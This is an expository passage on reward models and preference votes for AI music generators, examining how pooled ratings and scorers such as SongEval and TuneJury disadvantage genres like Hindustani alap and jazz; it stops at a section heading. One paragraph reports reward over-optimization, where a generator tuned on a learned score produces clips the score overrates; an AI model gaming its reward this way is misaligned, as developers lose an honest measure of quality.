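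Some noise has nothing to do with taste. In one set of paired comparisons, *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) found that annotators judging musicality chose the second recording 52.4% of the time, excluding ties. The order was random, so the quality of the music can't easily explain this.

Even stable disagreement may not come from communities. The 40% who dissent on one pair may be different people from the 40% who dissent on the next, as would happen if tastes varied only by individual. A community with shared tastes would produce the same dissenters across many pairs, particularly on prompts for its own music.

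### Is 60% really a ceiling?

The reward model's predictions matched users' preferences 60% of the time, as did the team's own judgments. This doesn't show that the model had learned everything there was to learn, because the rate at which two people agree differs from the best accuracy a pooled score can reach.

If a share p of listeners choose the more popular clip in a pair, the best pooled score predicts that clip every time and is right with probability p. Two listeners picked at random agree when both choose the popular clip or both choose the other, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.6 on every pair, they agree 52% of the time. For them to agree 60% of the time, p has to be about 0.72, and a pooled score could then be right about 72% of the time.

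The split could also vary from pair to pair. If everyone agreed on a fifth of the pairs and divided evenly on the rest, two random listeners would agree 60% of the time, and the best pooled score would also be right 60% of the time. So if the team members voted like randomly chosen users, 60% agreement is compatible with a ceiling on the pooled score's accuracy anywhere from 60% to 72%. Sampling error widens this range further, because with only 156 pairs the true rate of agreement could easily lie between 52% and 68%.

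The reward model may therefore have had room to improve. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* reports that TuneJury later reached 70.3% on held-out votes from other collections. The two results aren't directly comparable, because two clips from one generator are probably harder to tell apart than clips from different systems, but the later result shows that 60% isn't a general limit on predicting musical preferences.

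### Three tuned generators and a panel

MusicRL presents three tuned versions of MusicLM. Training made each version more likely to generate high-scoring music, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. MusicRL-R used the automatic measures of text match and sound quality, and MusicRL-U used the score learned from users. MusicRL-RU started from MusicRL-R and then used the user score.

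A panel compared the results on 101 prompts. Three raters judged each pair of clips, giving 303 ratings per comparison between two systems. Cideron and colleagues chose raters who were fluent in written English and had more than six years' experience listening to varied styles. The raters gave each clip one score from 1 to 5 for text match, sound quality and overall appeal combined.

| Version | Tuned on | Win rate against MusicLM | Average mark in all comparisons |
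|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Text match and sound quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | User votes | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | Text match and sound quality, then user votes | 87% | 3.82 |

MusicLM's average mark was 3.07. The win rates exclude ties. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons, tied 22% and lost 13%, which gives a win rate of 83%.

The score predicts only 60% of votes, but that was evidently good enough to improve the music for this panel. It also added something the automatic measures didn't capture, since MusicRL-RU beat MusicRL-R in 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Some of the improvement may well carry over to traditional music, because tuning on user votes raised the estimated sound quality from 3.5 to 4 out of 5, and a clean recording is as desirable for sitar music as for any other.

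The same tuning slightly lowered the measured match to the prompt, from 0.58 to 0.55 on MuLan's scale, and the match fell drastically when the researchers tuned the model too far. For a prompt requesting an alap, a lower match would mean the music is less like an alap, to the extent that MuLan can measure this.

The user score also predicted a larger improvement than the panel found. During tuning, the average score of the generated clips rose from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a clip that scores 3 points higher than another should be preferred about 95% of the time, but the panel preferred MusicRL-U to MusicLM in 74% of decided comparisons. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the panel consisted of different people and heard a version from partway through training. Still, a generator tuned on a learned score can learn to produce clips that the score overrates,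 and Cideron and colleagues report that this began within 2,000 training steps.

### Two sitar prompts out of 101

MusicRL describes the panel's prompts as a balanced range of genres, and they run from grunge to Gregorian chant. Two of the 101 mention a sitar. One asks for a slow sitar melody over the steady beat of a tabla, a pair of hand drums, which rules out an alap. The other asks for "Slow, melodic music backed by a sitar and strings", which nearly describes the fusion clip that insiders rejected in the earlier examples. Neither names a raga, so a rater who knew the music could not have judged the clip against a particular one. Only one prompt asks for Irish folk, with a mandolin and a "team whistle", presumably a tin whistle.

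The two sitar prompts account for six of the 303 ratings in each comparison. If MusicRL-R had gone from winning all six to losing all six, its win rate against MusicLM would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with the tuned versions being much better or much worse than MusicLM at Hindustani music. Even separate results for these prompts would have been weak evidence about authenticity, because the researchers did not choose raters for their knowledge of any particular tradition.

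Minority traditions were probably scarce in the tuning prompts as well. The researchers assembled roughly 4.4 million prompts for tuning the generator. About 4 million came from a language model's descriptions of 150,000 popular songs, and the users' own 300,000 prompts made up most of the rest.

### Users, raters and the missing community

Cideron and colleagues give a good reason for collecting votes from users. Developers often hire crowdsourced raters, who may live in different countries from the product's users and have different musical preferences. The researchers call this the population gap. They add that users are interested in the music, whereas paid raters need instructions, which can introduce biases. They acknowledge that their own evaluation has a similar gap, because users supplied the votes but selected raters judged the results. They propose measuring improvements from the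 users' point of view in future.

Closing this gap would make the evaluation fairer to the average user, but it wouldn't do much for a small community, because a group that makes up 20% of the audience would still make up only 20% of a perfectly representative sample. In the version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, Cideron and colleagues warn of a "majority bias", in which one demographic dominates the feedback and other musical styles lose out. They recommend seeking feedback from diverse groups and developing tools to detect such biases.

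MusicRL proposes research on training reliable reward models from smaller but highly relevant datasets, which could make it possible to adapt a generator to specific users. For Hindustani music, such a dataset might consist of votes on alaps by people who know the form. The paper also suggests keeping only votes that express a confident and clear preference, to reduce noise. This filter could work against personalisation, depending on how a developer identifies a clear preference. If the test is whether other users or the pooled model agree with the vote, the votes on alaps by people who know the form would be among the first removed.

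## Music Arena, CMI-RewardBench and TuneJury: pooling the open vote data

Google never released the MusicRL votes, but in 2025 several research groups published similar collections. One group, at Carnegie Mellon University, runs Music Arena, a website where visitors vote between machine-made clips. TuneJury, the open reward model from the first section, was trained on Music Arena's votes and three other open collections. Someone interested in Hindustani music could in principle fit a score to the votes of listeners who know it, but only if the collectors kept some record of who voted.

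### What Music Arena asks and records

Music Arena gives visitors free music in return for votes (Kim, Chi and colleagues, *Music Arena*, 2025). A visitor types a prompt, and a language model rejects it if it mentions real artists, copyrighted music or culturally insensitive themes. The site then picks two generators at random from those that can handle the request, since some can't produce vocals. It waits for both to finish so that a fast generator gains no advantage, and it hides how long each clip is. After playing at least four seconds of each clip, the visitor can vote for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the generators' names only after the vote, with a link to download the winning clip as a small reward for choosing one.

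For every vote, the site stores the prompt, both clips, the time of each play and pause, and any comments. It replaces the voter's IP address with a code computed using a secret key. The same address always gives the same code, so researchers can link one visitor's votes without learning who the visitor is. The complete example record that Kim, Chi and colleagues print has no field for the voter's country, musical training or familiarity with the style.

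In that example, somebody asked for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena itself, so this was presumably a developer trying out the site. The voter played about 49 seconds of a 192-second clip and all of a 30-second one, then voted for the longer clip. In a comment, the voter praised its quality, "though the style wasn't quite what I asked for". In a Bradley-Terry fit, this vote counts the same as one from somebody who thought the winner was the better Celtic punk.

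The trade may be common, because these are the votes in which *CMI-RewardBench* found that predicted musicality far outweighed predicted match to the prompt.

Short listening times also put slow music at a disadvantage. In conference slides on *Music Arena*, Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025) report that the median visitor listens to the first track three times as long as the second. If an alap comes second, the visitor may hear only a few seconds of it, when the raga has barely begun to take shape.

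The collection is still small. *CMI-RewardBench* counts 2,800 logged battles (the site's term for comparisons) up to December 2025. Removing failed generations, ties and "both bad" votes left 1,340. *APEX* (2026), a paper on predicting the popularity of AI-generated music, found 1,259 usable battles in the latest four months of data it used, 780 instrumental and 479 vocal. Music Arena describes the dataset as regularly updated, so the total has probably grown since.

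### A ranking averages over prompts too

Music Arena describes a planned public leaderboard that would give each generator one Bradley-Terry score, alongside details of its speed and training data. As noted in the first section, a single score can hide a generator's weakness in traditional music even if all listeners agree that it is weak there.

Suppose a generator wins 60% of its comparisons on 95% of the prompts. The other 5% ask for traditional music, and there it wins only 10%. Overall it wins

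0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 57.5%.

A rival that won 57% of contests on every kind of prompt would rank below the generator. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, winning 57.5% of contests against a single opponent corresponds to a lead of 52 points, and winning 60% to a lead of 70. Failing almost completely at traditional music therefore lowers the generator's lead by 18 points.

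More insiders among the voters would barely help if the prompts stayed the same, because their knowledge would matter on only one prompt in twenty. The data include the prompts, though not the voters' backgrounds, so anyone can rank the generators separately on the traditional prompts. But there are too few votes to do this well. Five per cent of 1,340 battles is 67, and the 17 generators in that collection form 136 possible pairings, so at least half of the pairings would never have occurred on a traditional prompt.

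### Private evaluators at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has more votes and different voters. Anyone can vote in its arena, but according to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only votes by its own "validated private evaluators" count towards the ratings. This seems to be a change, because the older *Instrumental Leaderboard* based its rankings on "blind user votes". Readers couldn't detect such a change from the Bradley-Terry scores alone.

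Artificial Analysis evens out the loudness of the tracks, and evaluators must hear at least ten seconds of each. The prompts come from a curated set and from user submissions that the company reviews. On its *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* leaderboard, 13 generators have between 3,037 and 3,337 comparisons each, or about 20,800 in all if each comparison counts for both generators. Suno v6 leads with 1,144 points, and most scores have a 95% interval of plus or minus 18 points. The generator in the example above also lost 18 points by failing at traditional music.

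The company also gives each prompt a genre tag and publishes a ranking for any genre with enough votes, which solves part of the problem of averaging over prompts. Its example tags are pop, hip-hop, electronic, classical or orchestral, and jazz and blues. If no other tag fits Hindustani music better, a prompt for an alap may be grouped with prompts for symphonies. Even a ranking for a dedicated Hindustani tag would reflect only these evaluators' opinions of alaps, and the methodology doesn't specify who they are, where they live or what music they know.

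*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that votes in live arenas "reflect the arena's users and prompts", which it lists as a limitation. Kim, Chi and colleagues expected Music Arena's visitors to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI. They also warned that such preferences might reward quality more than diversity, and so make generators' output less varied.

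### CMI-RewardBench asks two questions

*CMI-RewardBench* adds its own set of votes, CMI-Pref, in which 31 annotators judged 4,027 pairs of clips. The paper describes the annotators as experts. Annotators chose which clip in a pair followed the prompt better, regardless of how pleasant it was, and which sounded more like a finished, professional piece of music, regardless of the prompt. They also rated their confidence in each choice and wrote a short explanation.

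In 718 votes, or 18%, the annotator picked a different clip for each question. A site that asked only one question would have recorded a single winner for these pairs. Asking whether a clip follows the prompt comes much closer to asking whether it is an alap, but an annotator who doesn't know what an alap is would still have to judge by the instruments and the mood.

The question about musical quality also favors some traditions over others. The annotators' glossary lists "steady" and "driving" as good qualities in a rhythm and "unstable" as a bad one. It lists "wandering" and "repetitive" as faults in a melody. An alap has no fixed beat, and its melody can linger on a few notes for a long time. An annotator who followed the glossary could mark down a good alap for these traits, even if they liked it.

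Several annotators judged some of the pairs, which gave 644 pairs of votes to compare. The two votes agreed 69.1% of the time on following the prompt and 72.4% on quality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 for following the prompt and 0.45 for quality. When annotators judged the 500 test pairs again, they matched the original labels about 75% of the time on both questions.

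The researchers suggest that agreement on quality was higher because judging it takes less specialised musical knowledge. If they are right, expertise matters more for the question closest to authenticity, and some of the disagreement may be between people who know a style and people who don't. The agreement rates alone can't confirm this.

### Machine-made votes

Four thousand human votes are not many for training a network, so the researchers also had Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose AI model that accepts audio, judge about 130,000 pairs. The order of the clips affected its answers. One set of clips won 52% of the quality comparisons in the original order and 59% in the reverse order. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and kept the roughly 110,000 that got the same verdict both times.

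They trained their reward model, CMI-RM, first on these verdicts and then on human votes and ratings. It gives each clip two Bradley-Terry scores, one for musicality and one for match to the prompt. Adding the machine-made votes raised its average accuracy on the human test votes from 72.2% to 76.1%. The best version matched 78.2% of the human choices on quality, slightly more than the annotators who rejudged the test pairs. This is possible because, by the arithmetic in the previous section, when two people agree 75% of the time, a pooled score can match up to about 85% of individual votes.

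But all 110,000 verdicts came from one model, Qwen3-Omni, so they are closer to one listener's votes than to a crowd's. When Qwen3-Omni judged the same pair twice, it gave the same verdict on quality 94% of the time, but it agreed with only 60% of the human choices. Later training on human votes lowered CMI-RM's agreement with Qwen3-Omni, its teacher, from 81% to 64% on quality. For music that few people had voted on, there was presumably less to correct what CMI-RM had learned from Qwen3-Omni.

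CMI-RewardBench reports that its reward model, CMI-RM, tends to give higher musicality scores to classical, jazz and pop than to electronic and experimental music. Its pairwise accuracy was close to average even for the low-scoring genres, so the bias matters less when choosing between two clips for the same prompt than when filtering a mixed library by a score threshold. None of the genres the paper names is a non-Western tradition. CMI-RM also judges the match to a prompt better in English than in languages with little training data.

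Its scores for quality and fit to the prompt also have a correlation of 0.85, which the researchers take as a sign that the model has not fully separated them. A developer who uses the prompt-fit score to look for authentic alaps may therefore partly be selecting for polish, even though the annotators judged quality and fit differently in 18% of their votes.

### How TuneJury turns four collections into one score

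Yonghyun Kim, who led the Music Arena paper, also led the work on TuneJury, released in June 2026. It has a simpler design than CMI-RM and uses no machine-made votes. The paper by Kim and colleagues gives the details:

1. Two existing networks turn a clip into numbers. CLAP, which learned to match sounds with text, supplies 512, and MERT, which learned from music, supplies 1,024. Both are frozen, meaning that TuneJury's training doesn't change them.

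2. The text half of CLAP turns the prompt into another 512 numbers. If there is no prompt, TuneJury uses 512 zeros.

3. The small network that reduces these 2,048 numbers to one score has four hidden layers and about 2.8 million adjustable weights.

4. Training uses the usual logistic loss on pairs of clips and counts a tie as half a win for each clip.

Training on the votes updates only the small network, so it takes minutes on a single graphics processor but can't recover details that the frozen networks leave out.

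Kim and colleagues drop Music Arena's "both bad" votes and any battles that overlap with the CMI-RewardBench test. The first accuracy column below shows how often TuneJury picks the winner in held-out pairs from each source. The second shows its accuracy after the researchers retrain it without that source.

| Source | Training pairs | Raters | Accuracy with all sources | Accuracy without this source |
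|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 12,480 | Crowdworkers | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| SongEval | 2,491 | Professional musicians | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| MusicPrefs | 2,012 | Crowdworkers | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Music Arena | 571 | Site visitors | 80.0% | 75.0% |

SongEval is a set of song ratings, and its own scorer leans towards pop. Kim and colleagues turned the ratings into votes only where two songs' average ratings differed by at least half a point, which makes these pairs easier to predict. The Music Arena figures come from just 20 test pairs.

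Across all four sources, TuneJury picks the winner 70.9% of the time. AIME supplies 71% of the training pairs and 77% of the test pairs, so this figure largely measures how well TuneJury predicts AIME's raters. In their overview of the data, Kim and colleagues identify these raters as crowdworkers but don't give their countries or musical backgrounds. AIME's creators composed its prompts from labels instead of using listeners' own requests.

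AIME is also the only source that compares machine-made clips with real recordings, and its crowdworkers chose the real recording in only about 59% of those comparisons. TuneJury's rankings appear to partly reflect this weak preference for real music. On a separate collection in which raters scored real music highest for musicality, TuneJury ranked the real recordings third, behind two versions of the generator MusicGen. That test had only five sets of clips, so the order could easily change, but TuneJury could plausibly score a recording of a sitar player below a generated imitation.

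The prompt has little effect on TuneJury's predictions. Kim and colleagues compared its predictions with and without the prompt on 2,035 test pairs. They differed on only 169 pairs, of which TuneJury got 89 right with the prompt and 80 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. TuneJury will probably rank most clips the same way for "an alap" as for "relaxing sitar music".

### The case for pooling

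Many of the flaws that make a clip bad do so in any tradition. Distortion and sudden breaks spoil an alap as much as a pop song, and a reward model can learn about them from anyone's votes. The retraining experiments support this. A version of TuneJury trained without AIME's votes predicted 62.5% of them correctly, well above chance, so the other raters shared some of the preferences of AIME's crowdworkers. Adding AIME's votes to the training data raised accuracy by five percentage points.

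More votes also seem to produce a better model. TuneJury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with expert ratings of musicality in the MusicEval dataset. The correlation was 0.50 for a version of CMI-RM trained on 6,647 human judgements and no machine labels. TuneJury had more than twice as much human data, but the two models also use different networks, so data may not explain the whole difference. A community with a few hundred votes could hardly train a good model from scratch, but it might do much better by starting from a model trained on pooled votes.

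Pooling also makes results comparable. Before arenas, each research group ran its own listening test with its own raters, questions and systems, so a 60% win rate in one paper was hardly comparable to a 60% win rate in another. On a single leaderboard, the same pool of voters judges every generator under the same rules. Someone choosing a generator for background music can reasonably rely on that comparison.

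TuneJury's predictions are also well calibrated. When it gives a clip a 70% chance of winning, the clip wins about 70% of the time, and its predicted probabilities are off by 3.4 percentage points on average. When the scores of two clips are almost equal, TuneJury does no better than guessing, but when they differ by more than 2.64, it picks the winner about 97% of the time. A developer can therefore discard comparisons with close scores.

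But calibration is averaged over everyone who voted. In the first alap example, a model that gives the fusion clip an 80% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated, even though no listener who knows the tradition voted for it. A prediction may be confident only because few of the voters knew the music.

Overall accuracy is just as insensitive to a small group. Removing all 571 Music Arena pairs from the training data lowered it from 70.9% to 70.6%. If those pairs had come from one community, a developer who tracked only overall accuracy could have dropped them without noticing a loss.

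Two of the TuneJury researchers separately judged the same 30 pairs from Music Arena. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but one agreed with the visitors' votes on only 19 and the other on only 21. The two may have shared a standard that many visitors didn't, a difference that pooling the votes may hide. Or they may have listened more carefully than the visitors, who can vote after four seconds. Thirty pairs are too few to tell which, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

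### Could anyone separate a community's votes afterwards?

A developer can train one model on all the votes and still check how well it predicts each group's votes, if the data includes each voter's group. The table lists the voter information in the published descriptions of the datasets. For AIME, MusicPrefs and SongEval, it follows the TuneJury paper's overview, and the original files may contain more.

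| Dataset | Listener ID | Country | Musical background | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Arena | Coded internet address | None in sample record | None in sample record | About 3 in the first five weeks |
| Artificial Analysis | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| CMI-Pref | No personal identifiers | Not given | "Experts" | About 130 |
| AIME | Not given | Not given | Not given (crowdworkers) | Not given |
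| MusicPrefs | Not given | Not given | Not given (crowdworkers) | Not given |
| SongEval | Not given | Not given | Professional musicians | Not given |

This information is not enough to identify the Hindustani listeners in any of the six. The most specific description is "professional musician", which covers both a sitar player and a session drummer.

CMI-Pref has the most votes per person. If its files label each vote with an anonymous annotator ID, researchers could look for annotators who repeatedly disagree with the rest in the same way. But with 31 annotators, it is unlikely to include two from the same minority tradition.

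Music Arena does link each user's votes, but most users cast very few. The table's figure comes from a third-party summary of *Music Arena*, which reports 1,051 votes from 373 users by the end of August 2025, or about three each. Those votes also concern different clips, because every battle generates new ones. The earlier test for distinguishing a split audience from a hesitant one required each person to judge overlapping pairs, so three votes on three unrelated prompts are much less useful for it.

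The site has one advantage over AIME, because its voters judge clips made from prompts they wrote themselves. Someone who asks for an alap in a named raga probably knows more about alaps than a crowdworker paid to judge the same clips. Researchers could select such prompts and treat the people voting on them as a sample of informed listeners, but the sample would be very rough because a beginner can copy a raga's name from an encyclopaedia.

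An optional question on the consent page, such as which traditions a visitor plays or regularly listens to, would be more useful than recording the visitor's country. The server could easily look up the country before coding the address, but country is a poor guide to who knows the music. Music Arena would also have to recruit insiders, because if they took part in one battle in a hundred, its first 2,800 battles would have included only about 28 of theirs.

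## SongEval: a scorer that learned to favour pop

TuneJury's developers made some of their training pairs from the ratings in SongEval, a collection of mostly machine-made songs. SongEval also has its own scorer, which other researchers use as a reward model. The scorer learns from marks out of five instead of votes, so it doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula. If a minority's judgement disappears here too, the formula can't be the cause.

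### Four raters and five scales

For *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write prompts and lyrics in nine genres, from pop to "world music", and gave them to five song generators. The collection has 2,399 full-length songs in Chinese and English, including a few real recordings.

Sixteen people with musical training rated the songs, four to each song. They scored each song from 1 to 5 for overall coherence, memorability, natural breathing and phrasing in the vocals, clear structure, and overall musicality. These scales suit songs with verses and choruses. A memorable song, for instance, has something like a catchy melody or a lyrical hook that sticks after one hearing. A sitar alap has no chorus or vocals, and it would have been excluded because Yao and colleagues removed tracks without singing.

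*SongEval* says its marks are "not intended to represent personalized taste" but approximate a consensus of expert musicians. Outsiders can't check how much the raters agreed because, as *MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes, the data give only each song's average mark on each scale. A song that four raters marked 5, 2, 2 and 2 has the same average as one they marked 3, 3, 3 and 2.

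### Marks instead of votes

The scorer is a neural network trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and listeners' marks. When listeners disagree about a song, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of their marks.

Suppose 80% of listeners give a fusion clip 4 and an idiomatic alap 3, while the 20% who know the tradition give them 1 and 5. Both clips average 3.4, but the fusion clip would win a vote by 80 to 20, because marks record how strongly the insiders feel and votes don't. A clip's mean mark also doesn't depend on which other clips are rated, as long as listeners use the scale the same way, so adding a few bad student recordings wouldn't raise the alap's mean.

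But a reader can't tell from two scores of 3.4 that anyone disagreed. If the majority had given the alap 2 instead of 3, the fusion clip would lead by 3.4 to 2.6, and the insiders would have lost again. Averaging over people has these effects with or without Bradley-Terry.

### How developers use the scorer

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used SongEval twice to build the song generator in *DiffRhythm+*. They first combined it with Audiobox Aesthetics, a general audio scorer from Meta, to select 25,000 of about 120,000 hours of music for fine-tuning. Later they used SongEval to score batches of the generator's songs, and paired the best with the worst for direct preference optimisation. They kept a pair only if the scores were far enough apart and the winner scored above 3.

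They used only Audiobox for instrumental music because they say SongEval cannot score it. SongEval may handle instrumentals better than they thought, since in *CMI-RewardBench* it picked the winner in 77% of Music Arena's instrumental battles and 71% of the vocal ones.

SongEval is a good scorer on average. Zhuang and colleagues tested several reward models on 733 pairs of songs from Music Arena, and SongEval matched 70.8% of the visitors' choices, compared with 67.5% for TuneJury. A scorer with a good average can still be unfair to whole genres, especially those with few songs in the test.

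### How pop came to count as quality

In *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such unfairness. By their count, 1,131 of SongEval's songs are pop, 67 are jazz and 16 are world music. The pop songs have an average mark of 3.50 and the jazz songs 2.44. Rarity alone doesn't explain jazz's low marks, since the 106 country songs average 3.43 and the world music songs 3.23.

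Yao and colleagues' own table is quite different, with 459 pop songs, 133 jazz and 228 world. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Perhaps one table records the genre requested in the prompt and the other records the genre of the resulting song. If so, most requests for world music produced songs in other genres.

The low marks for jazz could be fair, because the generators may be bad at jazz. But the network can then learn to mark a song down for sounding like jazz, which predicts the scores of SongEval's songs well but penalises good jazz elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developer wanted to measure.

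To see whether SongEval had learned to favour pop, Zhang and colleagues scored real recordings from two public collections, with equal numbers from each of ten genres. On the first, MTG-Jamendo, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, much as in the training data. Under a rule like the one in DiffRhythm+, where a winner must score above 3, the average pop recording would qualify but the average jazz recording wouldn't. However, the jazz in this collection might have deserved its scores, since equal numbers don't guarantee equal quality.

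Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell pop from other music, and used its output to measure closeness to pop. The rank correlation between closeness to pop and SongEval's scores was 0.81 on MTG-Jamendo and 0.88 on the other collection, M6. They describe this test as a comparison of genre rankings, so each correlation was probably calculated from ten genre averages rather than hundreds of recordings.

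### Pop against other genres in human votes

SongEval might favour pop only because people do. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used CMI-Pref, the human votes collected for CMI-RewardBench, and labelled the genre of each clip with the AI model Qwen3-Omni. The table shows how often pop won in the human votes, and how often it won according to SongEval before and after a repair described below.

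| Pairing | Human votes | SongEval | Repaired SongEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop against jazz | 46.2% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Pop against rock | 64.5% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Pop against classical | 67.5% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Pop against hip-hop | 83.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% |

The human annotators chose pop more often than rock, classical or hip-hop, so an accurate model of their votes would also favour pop. SongEval favoured pop over rock and classical more strongly than the annotators did, and it favoured pop over jazz although the annotators slightly favoured jazz.

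The jazz result is weak evidence by itself. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many pairs it covers. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 13, in which case pop would have won six times with the annotators and eight times with SongEval. They also report that SongEval predicted 87.9% of the pop-jazz votes correctly. That figure can't come from the same pairs, because if the win rates are 15 points apart, SongEval and the annotators must have disagreed on at least 15% of the pairs.

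A much larger set of comparisons may well overstate SongEval's bias towards pop. Its verdicts came from Qwen3-Omni, which is a poor guide to human choices and may well be biased against pop. Qwen3-Omni chose pop over jazz 25% of the time, while SongEval predicted 80%, a far larger gap than in the human votes. But Qwen3-Omni also chose pop over rock only 25% of the time, compared with 65% in the human votes, although the two sets contain different clips.

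### Other scorers

Different scorers seem to favour different genres. CMI-RM, for instance, is biased towards jazz and classical as well as pop. A developer who filtered a mixed library with CMI-RM would probably keep more jazz than one who used SongEval, even if both wanted to keep the best music.

*The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a public competition at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, that also used SongEval's data as its training set. Eighteen teams submitted valid entries to the main track, which asked them to predict experts' marks for overall musicality. The entries often marked the best songs too low. The entry whose marks correlated most closely with the experts', at 0.71, scored only 12% on a measure of how well it identified top songs, and no entry exceeded 41%.

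These could be the good jazz and classical songs that Zhang and colleagues say SongEval undervalues. But Ma and colleagues don't break the results down by genre, so the missed songs could just as well be pop. The competition also couldn't penalise a scorer for sharing the experts' preferences, because it used the experts' marks as the correct answers. Ma and colleagues expect scorers like these to serve as reward functions for tuning generators.

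There is less direct evidence of bias between languages, partly because the collections cover so few. SongEval has only Chinese and English songs, and *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) adds 1,569 Chinese songs rated by four experts. A scorer trained on these would have to extrapolate to score a song in Hindi or Irish.

*MADB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection, might at least show whether trained raters fall into groups that judge music differently. Its 30 annotators rated 9,999 tracks, with about ten annotators per track. Each annotator rated roughly 3,300 tracks, so any two probably rated many of the same ones. With the individual ratings, researchers could look for annotators who consistently disagree with the others about one kind of music.

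### The repair

In ordinary training, every song's error counts equally towards the average, so pop accounts for nearly half of it. The network can lower the average considerably by scoring pop accurately, even if it scores other music less accurately. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues changed the training objective in two ways.

1. They cubed each song's squared error before averaging. A song with twice the error of another then counts eight times as much instead of twice, which makes the network work harder on songs that the shortcut gets wrong.

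2. They kept a running record of the average error in each genre and added a penalty for differences between genres. The penalty grows with the square of a genre's distance from the overall average, and genres that have been far from the average for a while get extra weight.

Training can reduce the penalty by making the scorer more accurate on jazz or less accurate on pop. The main error term discourages the second option, since it still rewards accuracy on every song.

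The repaired scorer matched 71.5% of the human votes, up from 68.7%. For pairs from different genres, agreement rose from 71.3% to 73.5%. Cubing the errors alone gave 69.9% overall, and the penalty alone gave 70.5%, so each helped. The repair also lowered the correlation between the scores and closeness to pop, to 0.62 on MTG-Jamendo and 0.68 on M6.

Accuracy also rose for pairs within one genre, from 66.9% to 70.3%, a larger gain than for pairs between genres. A flat bonus for pop would affect both songs in a same-genre pair equally, so removing it couldn't have produced this gain. The network may have stopped rewarding pop-like features within other genres, or it may have learned to judge unusual songs better.

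The preference for pop changed less consistently. As the table shows, the repair made the scorer's results for pop against jazz match the human votes exactly, but moved its results for pop against rock and classical further from them. I would trust the overall gain in accuracy more than the exact match on jazz, which may depend on a dozen or so pairs.

We can't learn much about Hindustani music from any of this. The human votes covered only pop, rock, hip-hop, jazz and classical. World music has just 16 training songs, and a large network could satisfy the penalty by memorising them.

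### One standard of quality

Zhang and colleagues assume that if we know a song's musical quality, its genre tells us nothing more about the rating it should get:

p(rating | quality, genre) = p(rating | quality).

This is reasonable for distortion or a singer who runs out of breath, which spoil a song in most genres, but less so for a steady beat, which helps a dance track and would be a mistake in an alap. The equation would hold again if quality meant "having the right rhythm for this kind of music", but the scorer would then need to recognise the kind of music to score the rhythm, so it couldn't learn to ignore genre.

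There is some evidence that people judge quality in this relative way. CMI-RewardBench's annotators were supposed to judge musical quality regardless of the prompt. Yet a version of CMI-RM that received the prompt predicted 75.6% of their choices, compared with 70.2% for a version without it. CMI-RewardBench suggests that an annotator who knows the prompt asked for a lo-fi sound may hear poor fidelity as a musical choice. It also suggests that the prompt may just help the network notice defects. Most of the gain came from prompts that included a reference recording, and text alone added only 1.6 percentage points.

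The equation also has no term for the listener. It corrects for the genre of the music, but the ratings for a genre might come entirely from people outside its community.

Suppose outsiders rate two alaps, giving the correct one 2 and a glossy, incorrect one 4. Insiders would have given them 5 and 1. Before the repair, the scorer has been trained on so few alaps that it gives both a 3, so its squared error against the outsiders' ratings is 1 on each clip. The repair trains it harder on alaps until it predicts 2 and 4. That error falls to zero, which makes Hindustani music the best-served genre in the collection by the developer's measure. Against the insiders' ratings, however, the error rises from 4 to 9 on each clip, and the scorer, which had rated the two alaps equally, now rates the incorrect one higher.

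A developer could instead group the errors by the rater's community. SongEval's published averages don't allow this because they don't show who gave each mark. Even with that information, a single score for the correct alap couldn't match both a 2 and a 5.

Still, a scorer that is fair to genres would prevent real harm to insiders as well as outsiders. If a developer filters a library with a single threshold and the scorer marks everything unlike pop down by a point, the filter removes good recordings of traditional music along with bad ones. Insiders and outsiders may disagree about which alap is best, but neither group gains from losing all of them. Correcting the scorer may also improve its ranking of alaps if the glossy one was ahead only because it sounded more like pop, and not because the raters preferred it.

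It is also easy to apply, since it needs genre labels for the songs but no information about the listeners. And it could keep more recordings by traditional musicians in a generator's training data. Without those recordings, the generator has little chance of producing an alap that insiders would accept, however well a later reward model represents their judgement.

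## Hindustani and Turkish makam music judged by listeners who know it

None of the collections discussed so far identifies listeners who know a minority tradition. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) recruited four such listeners for *Music for All*, two for Hindustani music and two for Turkish makam music. Four people are very few, but their votes can be compared with each other and with an automatic measure.

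In Hindustani music, a tala is the repeating cycle of beats that usually enters once the alap is over. A makam is the Turkish counterpart of a raga, and some of its pitches fall between the notes of a piano. An usul, the Turkish counterpart of a tala, is a repeating pattern of heavy and light strokes.

### Two generators and four listeners

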